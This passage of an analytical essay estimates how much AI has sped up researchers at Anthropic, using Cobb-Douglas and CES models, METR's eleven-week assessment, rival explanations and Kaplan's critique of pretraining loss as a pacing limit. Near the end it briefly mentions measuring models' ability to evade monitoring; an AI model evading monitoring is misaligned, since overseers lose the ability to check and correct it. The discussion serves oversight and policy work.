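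*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*).

*Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If *N* stays the same and code grows by a factor *M*, research grows by

*U* = *M*^*β*.

If half of working time is spent on coding, an eightfold rise in code multiplies research by *U* = 8^0.5 = 2.83. Each doubling of code multiplies research by 1.41, and an eightfold rise is three doublings.

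The table compares the Cobb-Douglas model with Amdahl's law. In both columns, coding becomes eight times as fast. In the Cobb-Douglas model, researchers spend the same share of their time on coding as before, so they produce eight times as much code.

| Share of time on coding | Speedup under Amdahl's law | Uplift in the Cobb-Douglas model |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.15 | 1.37 |
| 30% | 1.36 | 1.87 |
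| 50% | 1.78 | 2.83 |
| 80% | 3.33 | 5.28 |

The share of time spent coding is a guess. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The estimate depends heavily on this share, and falls below 2 if Anthropic's researchers spent less than a third of their time coding before AI.

### How easily code replaces other work

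Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily code can stand in for other work. A researcher might replace an afternoon's thought about which experiment to run with a program that runs all of them, but code can't replace every kind of judgement. Kwa therefore tries a more general formula with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1)).

*g* is again the factor by which coding has sped up. As in the "weak link" model of GitHub output, *σ* measures how easily one input can replace another, in this case code and other work. At *σ* = 0 they are perfect complements, like left and right shoes. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values the two are closer substitutes.

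Nobody outside Anthropic knows *g*. But the growth in code, *M*, equals *g* times the change in time spent coding, and if researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, then

*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1).

Setting *M* to 8 and *β* to 0.5 leaves one value of *g* and one of *U* for each *σ*.

| *σ* | Coding speedup, *g* | Share of time on coding with AI | Researcher uplift, *U* |
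|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | | |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift barely changes between *σ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 2, because a higher *σ* makes each line of code worth more but implies a smaller speedup, and these effects nearly cancel. At 0.5, extra code is worth little without other work to go with it, so researchers spend less time coding. Only a huge speedup could then have produced eight times as much code, and it frees enough time for about 1.7 times as much other work. At 2, researchers spend more time coding and cut other work to about a third of what it was, so a modest speedup is enough to produce eight times as much code.

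The near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence of the number 8. For small changes around *σ* = 1, Kwa derives

change in ln *U* ≈ *β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (*σ* − 1).

The square bracket is zero when ln *M* is 2, or *M* is about 7.4, and only 0.08 when *M* is 8. If code output had risen 20-fold, changing *σ* from 1 to 1.5 would raise the estimated uplift by about 17%. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's output keeps growing.

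Perfect complements (*σ* = 0) are impossible in this model because they can't produce an eightfold rise in code. At *σ* = 0, the CES formula becomes Amdahl's law, so code and other work grow by the same factor, which can't exceed 2 with half the time on coding. Kwa also considers values of *σ* below 0.5 implausible, since they require coding to be more than 23 times as fast and researchers to spend under 17% of their time on it.

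That conclusion assumes that researchers write only as much code as their research can use. If they write more, there could be a severe bottleneck elsewhere despite the eightfold rise, and the uplift could be much smaller. The "weak link" model gives some reason to suspect such a bottleneck, because its best-fitting *σ* was only 0.25, although that value comes mostly from work outside research.

### What the extra code is worth

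Wordier AI code would inflate the eightfold figure. Kwa compared the work of ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. They added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 to adjust for the extra length gives about 4.4 times as much code, and 4.4^0.5 is 2.1. Kwa calls the 1.83 estimate sketchy, which is fair because it comes from ten people using models from early 2025.

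The timing of the increase is evidence against a much larger correction for wordiness. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, so wordiness can explain the later growth only if newer models write much wordier code than older ones. Kwa has heard no sign of that, but points out that busy researchers may stop reading AI code, which can then become bloated.

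Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such work has some value to someone who chooses it freely. If AI makes it 25 times as fast, an hour with AI replaces 25 hours by hand. A sensible researcher would spend that hour only if it was worth at least an hour of core work, so each of the 25 hours is worth at least 4% of an hour of core work. But 4% is a low minimum, and people don't always choose sensibly. They may write code with AI because they enjoy it or because a manager counts it. Participants in METR's trial chose to use AI even though it slowed them down.

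Another version of the model divides code into low-stakes code, which AI speeds up a lot, and high-stakes code, which it speeds up less. Suppose researchers spent half their coding time on each kind before AI. To match the eightfold total, AI would have to make low-stakes coding 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. About three-quarters of the lines would then be low-stakes, but about three-quarters of the coding time would go to high-stakes work. The uplift would be 2.49 instead of 2.83. Kwa tries low-stakes shares from 30% to 90% and gets uplifts between 2.33 and 2.66. Also correcting for wordiness lowers that range to between 1.84 and 2.08.

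The way Anthropic counts people could also distort the figure. It counts anyone who wrote code in the previous 12 months as an "active contributor". If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would rise without anybody writing more. Kwa thinks a large effect is unlikely.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. The model assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. After weighing all this, Kwa settles on about 2.5.

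Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa inferred too much from one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, Anthropic would have about 2.7 times as much real code, and the uplift would be about 1.6. He expects that this early on "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Rush's assumptions are as defensible as Kwa's, so the eightfold figure is good evidence of a substantial uplift for researchers, but it is poor evidence on whether that uplift exceeded 2.

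### Researcher uplift and the pace of research

AI research also needs computing power. A researcher who thinks of ideas three times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, so the pace of research rises less than researcher uplift does. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If computing power stays fixed, an uplift of 2.83 raises the pace by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

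In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said its acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a lasting doubling, and that AI had mostly sped up engineering and had done less for research judgement. This is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because Anthropic was describing the pace of research and Kwa was describing the uplift to researchers. Applying both formulas to the first quarter's 5.8-fold rise in code gives a researcher uplift of 2.4 and a research pace of 1.6. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's number directly because it hasn't published its method.

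Growth in computing power also speeds up research, even if a threshold that counts only AI's contribution excludes it. Kwa imagines a case where computing power grows eightfold in two years and researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research would then go 5.1 times as fast, although AI's own contribution would have only just reached a factor of 2.

Doubling the pace of research would not necessarily double the growth in capabilities. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, and experiments also need computing power. Progress also comes from sources other than better algorithms, such as larger training runs.

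### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these conversions estimate progress from code or hours. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts from measured progress and investigates its causes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

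METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

As with the Mythos Preview breakpoint, the result depends on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress or may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

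Once unreleased internal models are included, Mythos Preview no longer looks like a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that it was. Anthropic's own estimate, published with an earlier model, had been about 1.7.

METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is just short of a doubling, but Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed its threshold.

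METR was more confident in ruling out growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause of the change, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also found no bottleneck to progress, although it understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

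Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that it had relied on this evidence, but it reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the results may not carry over to complex work without clear answers. METR's maintainer study and messiness scores are good reasons to take that possibility seriously.

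The access did expose a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it accepted that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. With so much uncertainty in both directions, "about 2" would have informed readers better than "not yet 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but concluded that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

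### Working back to researcher uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, asks how much AI must have helped researchers if it doubled the growth in capabilities. If half of that growth comes from better algorithms and half from more training compute, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total without faster growth in compute (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). If algorithms supply two-thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

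Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, so labour has to rise by the square of the improvement. Because AI's share is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the improvement in algorithms, which means an uplift of 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up a faster pace takes ever more labour. Including this effect, Cotra roughly estimates an uplift of 10 for late 2026. Hiring ten times as many people would have less effect, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times the useful work of one person.

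Cotra's estimate is four times Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter, and the difference in dates probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Under Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 2.5 would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and total capabilities grow only about 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast. So either researchers gained much more than Kwa estimates, perhaps in work other than coding, or Cotra's formula overstates the labour needed for a given acceleration, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits Cotra's estimate, but self-reports are weak evidence.

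### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use computing power to test ideas before the main training run. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase separately lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

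Under Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for roughly 55% of the combined gain, on a logarithmic scale, if labour and experimental computing power grow by the same factor. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%. Part of the disagreement is about what to count, since in Tadepalli's account the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful. The distinction still matters for policy because, if experiments need that much computing power, a government could slow research by limiting it.

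*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, raises a more basic challenge. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their improvement sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited later from the same kind of reinforcement learning.

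This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's does. It would account for METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when other companies were included, because the earlier period would already include OpenAI's speedup. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. Under this explanation, a one-off gain from a training method should leave Anthropic's models improving at a steady new rate, whereas under METR's, the rate should keep rising as AI gets better at research. METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continuing acceleration are among the parts Anthropic removed, so outsiders may have to wait for that evidence.

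### Anthropic's paper on measuring capabilities

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies limit their progress using measures that include pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text piece by piece. Its loss falls as it gives higher probabilities to the pieces that come next. Companies would agree on limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

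Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss makes a poor limit by itself. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later. These examples come from a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the last column is Anthropic's capability index:

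| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index, as much as Anthropic's models gained in a year before the acceleration. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. A limit on loss would have missed the change in training that made coding agents useful.

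A company could also change its loss figure by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. Companies calculate loss with their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, as oaoage notes. A limit might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

Kaplan wants companies to share measures of models' general capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two can come from tests on models, but the third also requires data on people and computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate computing power. Regular figures on how much computing power goes to experiments would help settle the dispute between METR and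 Tadepalli.
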